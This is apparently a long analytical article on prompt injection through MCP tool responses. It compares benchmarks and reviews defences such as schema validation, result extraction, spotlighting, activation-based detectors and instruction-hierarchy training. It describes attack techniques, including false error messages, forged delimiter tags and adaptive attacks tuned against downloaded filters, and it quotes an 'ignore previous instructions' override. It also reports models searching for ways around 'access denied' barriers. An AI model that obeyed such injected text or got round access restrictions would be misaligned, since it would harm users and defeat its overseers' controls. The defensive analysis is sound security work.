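On average, attacks through replies worked about twice as often as attacks through descriptions, but the pattern varied by model. Seven of the ten models, including all the Llama and Qwen models, were more vulnerable to replies. The other three were more vulnerable to descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 much more so and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly. Syed and Yasaei's five agent models also followed hostile text far more often in descriptions. One possible explanation is that some developers trained their models to distrust tool results before training them to distrust tool descriptions, though the benchmark can't confirm this. The attacks also used different wording in the two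 places, so position may not fully explain the difference in success rates.

Fake user messages succeeded against GPT-5 once and false errors four times, out of 305 attempts each. This is the clearest evidence in the benchmark that a model can resist fixed hostile replies almost completely. Such resistance may not extend to other parts of MCP, because the same model followed nearly half of the hostile descriptions.

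These tests favored the reply attacks because the agent had no harmless version of the tool it needed, so it had to call the hostile one. The researchers also ran tests with a harmless alternative present, where the attack could work only if the agent chose the hostile tool. When the hostile tool was advertised as the best one, the average success rate was 32.4% for fake user messages and 30.4% for false errors. When it only had a name similar to the harmless tool's, false errors succeeded in 14.6% of cases. A user who has installed just one weather server is closer to the first situation, because the agent has nowhere else to get a forecast.

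The benchmark's overall average, 40.35%, is a poor measure of how often hijacking succeeds, because it includes attacks in which the agent only gives a tool the name of the model it runs on. Those attacks worked in 76.5% of cases and would rarely do much damage. The paper's introduction also mentions a peak of 75.83%, but that figure doesn't appear in the main results, where the highest average for any model is 60.94%.

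Capability alone doesn't predict how often the attack succeeds. The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. That may have been roughly true of the models they tested, but it doesn't fit GPT-5's results for replies or the results for Anthropic's models in the 2026 framework study. Anthropic's newer models had rates below 2% in that study, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3 in the same study. What each developer trains for is a more plausible explanation than capability.

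### Does MCP itself make the attack easier?

Agents used tools before MCP existed, and Willison has argued that the weakness is not specific to the protocol. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how much MCP adds to the risk. They assembled 847 attack scenarios, mostly adapted from two existing benchmarks, and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

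For the baseline, the researchers connected the same tools through direct function calls instead of MCP servers. They used the same hostile text and prompting method, and added delays to match MCP's response times.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
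| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Hostile sampling request | No equivalent | 67.2% | – |

Maloyan and Namiot write in their summary that MCP raises success rates "by 23–41%". That range leaves out the first row, where the difference is 16.6 points. The figures are also percentage points rather than percentages, so the relative increase for tool responses is about 83%. Elsewhere they compare their MCP results with figures published for the original benchmarks and report an increase of only 7 to 15 points. That comparison is looser because the published figures come from other models.

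The baseline is sensible in principle, but it makes the result for tool responses hard to explain. A model that calls functions directly also receives their results in its context, with no more protection than MCP provides. If the tools, hostile text and prompts were identical, the model's context should have been almost the same in both conditions. Perhaps the MCP version wrapped the results in different text, or the two set-ups differed in some other way that the paper doesn't mention. The paper also doesn't define a successful attack. Until someone repeats the experiment and publishes the full contexts, the increase from 28.4% to 52.1% is a reason to investigate, but not strong evidence that the protocol itself nearly doubles the risk.

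The increase for attacks across servers is easier to explain, because MCP simplifies connecting tools from different developers to one agent. In another test, the researchers varied the number of uncompromised servers connected alongside one compromised server. The success rate rose from 47.8% when the compromised server was alone to 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. This is consistent with each extra server giving the attacker more tools to misuse, though a direct-call agent with the same tools might show a similar rise.

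The 67.2% success rate for sampling attacks has no baseline because ordinary function calls have no equivalent of sampling. The attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% against GPT-4o and 72.1% against Llama 3.1 70B. The server labels its text as coming from the user, which may be why these attacks worked more often than manipulated responses. They are becoming less important now that the protocol has deprecated sampling.

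### Why the rates can't be ranked

It would be a mistake to read the four studies as estimates of the same quantity. The table sets out the main differences.

| Study | Most recent models tested | Hostile text | What counts as success | Rate for replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Fixed | A harmful call, or a request to the attacker's address | Not given separately |
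| Li and colleagues | GPT-5, GLM-4.6 | Refined for each task | Goal fully achieved, as graded by a language model | 74.4% on GLM-4.6, 24.5% on other models |
| *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed | Change in the workspace | 45.7% and 39.2% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Mostly adapted from older benchmarks | Not defined | 52.1% |

Some MCP studies use a weaker test than any of the definitions in the table. *MCPTox* reports success rates of up to 72.8% and *MCP-ITP* 84.2%, both for poisoned descriptions. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, these studies check whether the model produces the attacker's intended call, not whether the call runs and does harm. A call can still fail after the model writes it, for instance because a file is missing or the framework rejects the arguments. Because 72.8% is the highest rate in *MCPTox*,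 *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* compares it with its own highest rate for a single model, 49.7%, rather than with its 22.9% average.

An average also depends on which models are tested. The framework study's overall rate would have been about 1.3% if it had tested only its three most resistant models, and about 46% with only the three least resistant. A company that has chosen its model needs the rate for that model, ideally measured with hostile replies written to defeat it. No study here provides such a rate for a model released in 2026. Developers publish their own robustness figures, but they use different tests.

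### One hundred responses at 1% each

Even a low success rate can matter if the attacker gets many attempts. Suppose each hostile response has probability $p$ of hijacking the agent, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th response. A rate of 1% is close to GPT-5's 1.3% for false errors, and a hundred responses isn't many for an agent that uses a server every day. Zhao and colleagues note that most hosts start a configured local server at every launch without asking the user again, so a hostile one can stay in use for a long time.

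It is doubtful that each response has an independent 1% chance of success, because a model that ignores a piece of text in one task will probably ignore it again when the task is repeated. The framework study provides some evidence for this. Its researchers ran all 9,720 combinations twice, and the two runs agreed in 93.5% of cases. If every combination had the same 22.9% chance of success each time, they would have agreed in only about 65% ($0.229^2 + 0.771^2 \approx 0.65$). Success therefore depended mostly on the particular model, framework and scenario, and only a little on chance.

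In the extreme case, a certain response would always work on 1% of agents and never on the other 99%. Sending it a hundred times to one randomly chosen agent would then have a 1% chance of succeeding, not 63%. The true figure for an attacker who never changes the text is probably between the two.

An attacker who does change it may do better than the formula suggests, because each failure can help improve the next attempt, as it did in the experiments on GLM-4.6. But the attacker usually has to infer a failure from the agent making no further call or calling again without the requested data. Failures can also end the attack early. In the framework study, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. A user who reads such a refusal may remove the server long before the hundredth response.

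Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker with many targets, who doesn't need to hijack any particular user's session. If a hostile server sends one response to each of 10,000 users and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of hijacks is 100, whether or not the outcomes are related.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Zhao and colleagues built working examples for all 12 of their attack categories, including attacks through tool output, and found them effective even against advanced combinations of host and model. Success depended on the host's design, the model's safety training and the user's awareness. Getting a hostile server to users also appears to be easy. Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker can generate large numbers of malicious servers at virtually no cost, and that existing scanners are not enough to detect them. Maloyan and Namiot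 found that 73% of 127 installation guides for MCP servers included instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

In at least one well-known case, a malicious MCP server was in real use. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through Postmark, was secretly copying users' messages to its developer. Postmark had not published the package. Earlier versions worked normally, but an update added a blind-copy recipient to every outgoing email.

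This theft didn't require response injection. Users wanted the agent to pass complete emails to the server, and the server's own code sent the extra copies. The emails would have leaked even if the model had resisted all hostile text. Checking the server's replies wouldn't have exposed the theft either, since a reply only had to confirm that the email had been sent. The case confirms that people install malicious MCP servers and trust them with private data, but it provides no evidence about how often agents obey hostile replies.

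As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a malicious MCP server hijacking an agent through its responses outside a test. The August 2026 campaign that Fogel describes came close, but its server put the hostile instructions in replacement tool descriptions, and he identifies no victims. JFrog's attack on oatpp-mcp and Invariant's on GitHub were research demonstrations.

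That absence is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare, because they would be hard to notice. The hostile text may exist only in a reply that the user never opened, and a remote server can send it once and behave normally afterwards. An investigator would need a log of the exact responses, which many users don't keep. Attackers may also have had little reason to inject responses so far, since a malicious local server can steal files with ordinary code, and an email server like postmark-mcp already receives the emails.

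## Checking the response before the model reads it

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) examined which part of an MCP system can stop each kind of attack. They sorted 49 attacks into six layers. An attack's primary layer is the earliest point at which somebody has enough authority and information to prevent it, and its secondary layer is the fallback. They also judged which attacks each of 13 existing security tools covers. The table gives the best score any single tool reached in each layer.

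| Layer | What a defender controls there | Best coverage by one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and refusals | 44% |
| Host | Permissions, and which of the model's calls run | 38% |
| Client | How software parses and checks messages | 36% |
| Server | The tool's code and what it returns | 50% |
| Transport | The connection between client and server | 50% |
| Registry | Which servers and updates reach users | 100% |

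"Coverage" here means that a tool is in a position to detect, block or limit an attack, even if no one has measured whether it does. The paper's figures for transport are also inconsistent, since its text lists one tool with some coverage and its table lists three. Four of the 13 tools only scan configurations and descriptions before the agent runs, so they never inspect live replies.

The study classifies response injection, which it calls "function return injection", under the server layer. This is reasonable when an honest server passes on a stranger's text, because the server's developer knows which fields strangers can write to. This classification doesn't help when the attacker runs the server.

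The Model Context Protocol has the same weakness. In both the June 2025 and July 2026 versions of the specification, servers *must* sanitise their outputs, while clients *should* validate results before passing them to the model. Because "should" is only a recommendation, a client with no validation can still claim to follow the protocol.

A user facing a hostile server needs software that checks each reply before the model reads it. The check can run in the client or in a gateway, a program that relays messages between clients and servers. A gateway can protect many clients at once, but it normally sees only the call and the reply, not the user's request, which makes it harder to tell whether a reply is relevant. In either place, the check has to cover every part of the result that the model will receive.

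### Schema validation

The strictest check compares the structured part of a result with a schema and rejects anything that doesn't fit. The specification's weather tool has number fields for temperature and humidity and a text field for a description of the conditions. The client would reject a sentence in the temperature field, but it would accept three paragraphs of instructions in the conditions field, because the schema only requires text there.

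Another gap in the example schema is that it doesn't forbid extra fields. JSON Schema, the language in which servers write these schemas, permits them by default, so a result with the three expected fields and a fourth called "note" would pass.

Both gaps are easy to close for a forecast. A stricter schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "temperature": { "type": "number", "minimum": -90, "maximum": 60 },
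    "conditions": {
      "enum": ["Clear", "Partly cloudy", "Cloudy", "Rain", "Snow"]
    },
    "humidity": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 }
  },
  "required": ["temperature", "conditions", "humidity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The server supplies the schema, though, and an attacker has no reason to write a strict one. A malicious server can declare a single text field, return any text, and still comply. The check protects the user only if someone on the user's side writes the schema, or at least reviews it and stores a copy. A company that relies on a dozen tools could do this, but someone who installs a new server every week probably won't. A legitimate server would also fail the check against the schema above if it added "Fog" to its list of conditions.

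Validation also doesn't protect the model if the client then forwards the unchecked text copy, as most of the open-source clients surveyed earlier do. A safer client would discard the server's text and write its own from the validated values. This works only for servers that return structured data, which few of the surveyed servers did.

A server can also avoid a schema for forecasts by reporting an error, unless the client has a separate rule for errors. The specification's example of a tool execution error contains a text message and no structured data, so the schema doesn't apply to it.

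A limit on length is much cruder, but it applies to any text. For agents that use WebMCP, a browser feature through which web pages offer tools to AI agents, Chrome for Developers (2026) advises setting a token limit for every incoming response and rejecting anything longer. A companion page for tool authors, also from Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends keeping each output under 1,500 characters. Length limits restrict elaborate attacks, such as pages of forged reasoning, but a false error like the one from Kosman's calculator needs only a sentence or two.

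### Passing on only the values the task needs

A fixed schema suits a tool that always returns the same few values. For less predictable results, a language model can pick out what the agent needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, describe one way to do this:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the defence asks the model what data it expects back, in what format and within what limits. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120.
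2. The tool runs and returns its result.
3. The defence gives the model the result together with those expectations, and the model extracts the smallest set of values that the agent needs for its next step.
4. The agent receives those values and nothing else.

Suppose the agent needs an email address, and the contact tool also returns a phone number, a description and some comments. The agent gets only the address, so an instruction in the comments never reaches it. Kosman's false error should also fail, because an agent that asked for a sum expects a number.

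The model generates its expectations before the reply arrives, so the reply can't change them. But the model bases them on the tool's description, so a hostile server can still influence them through that description. A weather server, for example, could describe its forecasts as including a free-text advisory, and the model might then expect one.

Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the whole text. For these, Yu and colleagues add a second module, CheckTool, which shows the result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, CheckTool treats the text as suspicious and either returns an error to the agent or asks the model to delete the passage that prompted the call.

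Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in banking, travel, team messaging and office work. The table shows the results for the most effective attack, which puts the hostile instructions after a heading that marks them as important. Each cell gives the results for gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, in that order.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
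|---|---|---|
| None | 26% / 22% / 30% | 62% / 49% / 84% |
| Extraction, then CheckTool | 0.5% / 0% / 0.1% | 48% / 29% / 45% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 23% / 13% / 25% | 70% / 51% / 80% |
| User's request repeated after the result | 15% / 12% / 17% | 69% / 55% / 77% |
| Trained detector | 4% / 5% / 6% | 39% / 34% / 37% |

Extraction with CheckTool nearly eliminated these attacks, but it also reduced the share of tasks Qwen3 32B completed from 84% to 45%. A user who is rarely attacked would notice the failed tasks long before any security benefit. According to the study, mistakes in the extra processing caused the drop.

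Extraction alone reduced task completion less. Qwen3 32B completed 64% of tasks with it, and 72% when the extraction step could also read the whole conversation, while average attack success stayed around 1%. The same change cut Llama 3.1 70B's completed tasks from 38% to 26%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the extra context helps models with stronger reasoning but confuses weaker ones. All three models are now old, so a current model might lose fewer tasks.

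The near-zero success rates may not hold against a hostile server. The extracting model has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can address instructions to it. The format limits also depend on that model's judgement. A developer could tighten them by having ordinary code check the extracted values, so that an instruction would at least have to look like a number or a date. AgentDojo's attacks insert generic wording into otherwise honest results, whereas an attacker who runs the server can tailor the entire reply to the call.

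A strict extraction step also discards the error messages that an agent needs to correct its calls. If the step allows error messages, it also lets false ones through.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a looser variant that deletes whatever looks like an injection and keeps the rest. Their "Sanitizer" is a language model that receives the user's task, the tool call and its result. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 58% to 0%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 74% of tasks with the Sanitizer, compared with 83% without it. Under attack, it completed more tasks with the Sanitizer (69%) than without it (50%), because the injections no longer distracted it.

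On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 69% to 16%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16% to the benchmark's scoring. Some of its attack tools return output that looks harmless, so the Sanitizer doesn't change it, but the benchmark counts any call to those tools as a successful attack.

They take the perfect scores mainly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, and don't claim to have solved the problem. The benchmarks have weak attacks, flawed success measures and some programming errors. Kosman's false error would be a harder test for this kind of filter, because it reads like a legitimate request for a missing argument.

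### Labelling tool results as untrusted

A client can also leave the text intact and tell the model to treat it as data. Keegan Hines and colleagues described this technique in 2024 and called it "spotlighting". Chrome for Developers recommends two forms of it for WebMCP agents.

In delimiting, the client wraps each tool result in special characters or tags, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow any commands between them. This adds very little text. But an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the reply, so that everything after it appears to come from outside the untrusted block. To counter this, agent-browser, a tool AI agents use to operate a web browser, includes a nonce in its markers, a single-use value that the page can't know in advance.

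With encoding, the client converts the result to Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The attacker's text can't imitate a tag, because any tags in it are unreadable until the model decodes the string. Encoding makes the text about a third longer, and the model has to decode it correctly. According to Chrome's guidance, delimiting suits low-risk uses and encoding suits high-risk ones.

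Delimiters have a small measured effect. In the AgentDojo table they reduced attack success by 3 to 9 percentage points, and repeating the user's request after the tool result worked better on all three models. With GPT-4o, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that delimiters reduced attack success from 58% to 42% on AgentDojo but brought no improvement on Agent Security Bench. Neither study tested encoding. Ye and colleagues found that how a model identifies the speaker depends more on style than on markers, which may explain why delimiters have so little effect.

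Encoding prevents forged tags, but the model may still obey instructions in the text it decodes. Chrome's sample system prompt therefore tells the model to decode the data only to evaluate it and never to follow commands in it, which again relies on the model to comply.

WebMCP lets a tool's developer set `untrustedContentHint` to declare that the tool returns user comments or other outside data. Chrome for Developers suggests the hint as a way for honest sites to protect their users, but a malicious developer will leave it off. An agent that spotlights only the marked results would trust the attacker's text more than an honest site's comment section.

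The client should therefore label every result itself, whatever the server declares. For example, agent-browser marks all names, descriptions, schemas, annotations and results from web pages as untrusted. Its documentation describes these labels as "provenance cues, not a prompt-injection security boundary". Similarly, the MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

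### Detectors that score the text

A detector scores text for signs of an injection, and the client blocks the tool result if the score is too high. Chrome's guidance suggests running a detector on all tool output and returning an error to the agent when it flags something. Many detectors are small language models trained on examples of attacks. The one in the AgentDojo table, released by ProtectAI in 2024, reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 6%.

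It also reduced the share of tasks that gpt-oss-120b completed without an attack from 62% to 39%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also saw a drop with GPT-4o and an injection detector, from 83% to 41%. Those runs contained no attacks, so every alarm in them was false. Most users will switch off a detector that blocks harmless results often enough to halve the number of tasks an agent completes.

Even a much better detector has trouble with rare attacks. Suppose one response in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true share of hostile responses. Among a million responses there would be 100 hostile ones, of which the detector catches 95. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses. The chance that a given alarm is real is

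$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

Someone who reviews these alarms will see about 105 false ones for each real one, and will probably start dismissing them. If the client instead blocks flagged results automatically, a 1% false alarm rate gives an agent that makes 50 calls to honest servers about a 40% chance of losing at least one good result ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$), assuming the false alarms are independent. Claude alone handled 1.2 billion tool calls a month in early 2026, and at that volume the same rate would produce about 12 million false alarms a month.

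For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, which means flagging only one honest response in 10,500. A second detector that re-examined every flagged response could get close to that half. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the pair would catch about 90% of attacks. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors will probably flag an honest error message that sounds like an order.

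MCP-Guard, one of the tools that Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed, works similarly. This proxy first looks for known patterns, then applies a trained detector, and sends uncertain cases to a larger language model. Obvious cases take little compute, and the slower model checks only a fraction of the traffic.

A client can also count alarms by server. A server whose replies set off the detector 30% of the time stands out when the usual rate is 1%. Counting wouldn't catch a server that sends one hostile reply and then behaves normally.

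### Detectors that measure the model's internal activity

Other detectors look for the effect of hostile text on the model's internal activity. They act slightly later than the checks above because the model has to process the text first, but most can still stop the agent before it writes its next call. They require access to that internal activity, which the operator of an open model has but the customer of a closed one normally doesn't.

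Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Conversation Drift in MCP via Latent Polytope*, compare each new input with a set of harmless reference queries. At each layer of the model they add up the distances

$$D^{l} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left\lVert \mathrm{Act}(q, l) - \mathrm{Act}(a_j, l) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathrm{Act}(q, l)$ is the list of numbers representing the last token of the input $q$ at layer $l$, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the reference queries. A large $D^l$ means the input affects the model differently from the harmless examples. The full method compresses the lists of numbers and uses a decision tree to classify the input based on the distances.

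Shi and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.915 throughout. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested small models that are now old (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B), and took the harmless inputs from sets of ordinary questions. One of the study's examples contrasts a question about a rock band with an order to ignore previous instructions and express hatred of humans. These are much easier to tell apart than a false error and a real one.

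*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports a harder test on two current open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security vendor Operant AI, adapted five methods to the same prompts, each containing a task and some external content. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless controls. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and the best method differed between the two models.

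They then separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it ignored. Each cell gives the AUROC for Qwen, then Gemma.

| Method | What it measures | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | How far attention shifts away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.887 | 0.691 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has encountered an injection | 0.873 / 0.855 | 0.812 / 0.615 |
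| Role Confusion | How much the text resembles a system instruction to the model | 0.822 / 0.802 | 0.631 / 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Concepts that the model is ready to put into words | 0.753 / 0.519 | 0.850 / 0.788 |
| PIShield | Differences between clean and injected prompts at one layer | 0.637 / 0.821 | 0.898 / 0.980 |

PIShield had the best overall score on Gemma, but on both models it was better at detecting attacks that would have failed anyway than attacks that would have worked. On Qwen, it detected the successful attacks only modestly better than chance. A high overall score can therefore hide poor performance on the attacks that do harm. Attention Tracker was better at detecting the successful attacks, which makes sense because a model has to attend to an injected instruction to follow it.

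Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. The model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that didn't defend the user in 47% of the 634 turns where an injection was present and the exposure probe had flagged it. This result is a reason to let separate software act on the probe's signal instead of leaving the decision to the model.

The test has limitations. The prompts marked the boundary between task and external content more clearly than a real agent's context might, and the adapted methods are not exact copies of the originals. AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, so a detector can score 0.95 and still perform badly at the very low false alarm rates needed when attacks are rare.

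### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Attackers who adapt their text to a published filter usually defeat it, according to the research that *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises. Most of the success rates above come from attacks written without the defence in mind, so they best describe attackers who don't know about the filter or don't try to evade it. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks, but only against the models, and the attacker never saw the detectors' scores.

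*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection on web pages, includes a test that more closely imitates a determined attacker. If an injection fails, one model reviews what the agent did, another revises the injected text, and the benchmark restores the starting conditions for the next attempt. A hostile server can't reset a user's session like this, but its operator can download an open-source filter and practise on a private copy before attacking anyone.

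*Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests that the most robust defences use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. A client always knows which server sent a reply, however the server words it. The client can use that knowledge to decide how much the reply may influence, though not to judge whether the reply is honest.

### False answers in the right format

None of these checks catches a plausible false answer. If the weather server reports 25°C when the real temperature is 5°C, the number fits the strictest schema, and the extraction step passes it on because it is the value the agent needs. A label won't stop the agent from using the number, since the user asked for the temperature, and a detector won't flag it because it contains no instruction.

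Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this "data tampering" and list it separately from hostile instructions in a reply. Yu and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation of their method. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a Doctor John, but the contact record gives the attacker's email address. The agent calls only the tools that the task requires, yet sends the money to the wrong person. AgentDojo focuses on unauthorised tool calls, so the near-zero attack success rates that Yu and colleagues report are almost no evidence of how well their method stops data tampering.

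An agent can sometimes detect a false response by checking a second source. It could compare two weather services, or check the doctor's address against an earlier invoice. But many tools have no second source. For example, a hotel's server is usually the only place to find out whether the hotel has a room.

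## Training models to disregard instructions in tool output

Some hostile replies will get past every check in the client, and then the outcome depends on the model. Developers train models to rank text in the context by its source. The system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and a tool result ranks below both. In the earlier flight example, a model that has learned the ranking should book the flight and ignore the tool's instruction to book a hotel.

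### Ranked sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed this ranking. It compared a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Real operating systems give most programs fewer privileges. The paper argued that models should similarly defer to the higher-ranked instruction whenever two conflict.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since written the idea into the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, tool output has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information unless a user or developer explicitly gives the tool authority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has much the same rule for tool results, documents and search results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions,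 Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but it should take into account that the email contains them.

### How the training works

The training has roughly these steps:

1. Developers build conversations in which two sources conflict, such as a user who wants a flight and a tool result that orders a hotel. A language model can write such examples in bulk.
2. They reward the response that keeps to the user's task. The 2024 researchers did this with GPT-3.5, using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce responses that people would rate highly.
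3. A red team, whose job is to attack the developer's own model, looks for hostile text that still works. The developer adds these attacks to the training and repeats the process.

The summary of the 2024 method in step 2 comes from *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The paper's own method uses five ranks, while earlier published methods used only three or four. Its training also penalizes serious violations more heavily, so the model is penalized more for letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules than for mishandling a conflict between two low-ranked sources. OpenAI released its own training dataset, IH-Challenge, with *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026).

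Language models now do much of the red-teaming. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to look for injections that unfold over many steps. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist that class. The Decoder reports that one such discovery led to a security update for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI trained its current attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

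Models also learn the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in recorded conversations the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt, so a model trained on them learns to do the same. That model's conversations may then be used to train later models, which reinforces the habit.

### When text gets the wrong rank

Training a model to trust some sources more than others makes it easier to attack through the trusted ones. *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack called ChatInject, in which tool output contains forged markers that make it look like a message from a higher-ranked source. A model trained to favour that source is then more likely to follow the forged message.

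MCP can give an attacker's text a high-ranking label without any forgery. For example, a host may put a server's usage hints in the system prompt, or accept a sampling request whose text the server has labelled as the user's. Training can't correct either mistake, because the model is treating text of that rank as it was trained to. The host has to avoid giving a server's text a high rank.

Text that users paste into their own messages causes a similar problem. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, covers cases where the model follows instructions inside pasted text, and suggests marking the text as pasted. This behavior may be related to a warning in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

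### When the agent should do what a tool suggests

A model shouldn't ignore every instruction in a tool result. If a booking server advises the agent to try a future date, the agent should usually do so, even though tool output is the lowest-ranked source of instructions.

Treating the message as information avoids this problem. The agent learns that the date was wrong and tries another because the user wants a flight, which is a good reason whether or not the server suggested a new date. The same reasoning should protect against Kosman's calculator, because a user who wants to add 2 and 3 has given the agent no reason to hand over a private key.

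Other cases are much less clear. Suppose the user wants to fly to Japan, and the booking server asks for a passport number, which the agent can find in a scan among the user's files. Airlines need passport details for international flights, so the request may well be necessary for the booking, but a hostile server could send the same message. The agent could ask the user, who can at least decide whether to share the number with this server.

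Attackers can also take advantage of a vague request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, an email about a company restructuring. Among ordinary action items, the email claimed that the assistant was authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. An agent with such broad instructions could easily mistake the email's requests for part of its task. OpenAI compares detecting an attack like this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

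Some text in tool output should even override what the user wants. If an agent gets an "access denied" error, OpenAI intends it to respect the restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's tests of such situations, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. This case and the flight date both fit a rough rule that a tool result may make the agent do less, or do the same task differently, but shouldn't lead it to use data or permissions the task doesn't need. A hostile server could still stop a task with a false refusal, though that would usually do less harm than a stolen key. The rule is harder to apply to the passport case, because people can reasonably disagree about what the task needs.

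Astra paid close attention to error messages in Xu and Wu's experiment, which showed that training against attacks hasn't made it ignore legitimate tools. This is somewhat reassuring about its usefulness, but it also suggests that a fake error message that looks ordinary may be a more promising attack than an obvious command.

### The developers' own figures

In OpenAI's internal test, which uses attacks generated by GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so these attacks are probably easier for it to resist than attacks made with different methods. TechRepublic adds that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use.

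Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, provides a more independent benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their results on it as the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Anthropic figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Published by | Attack success within 15 attempts |
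|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards enabled | OpenAI | 8.5% |

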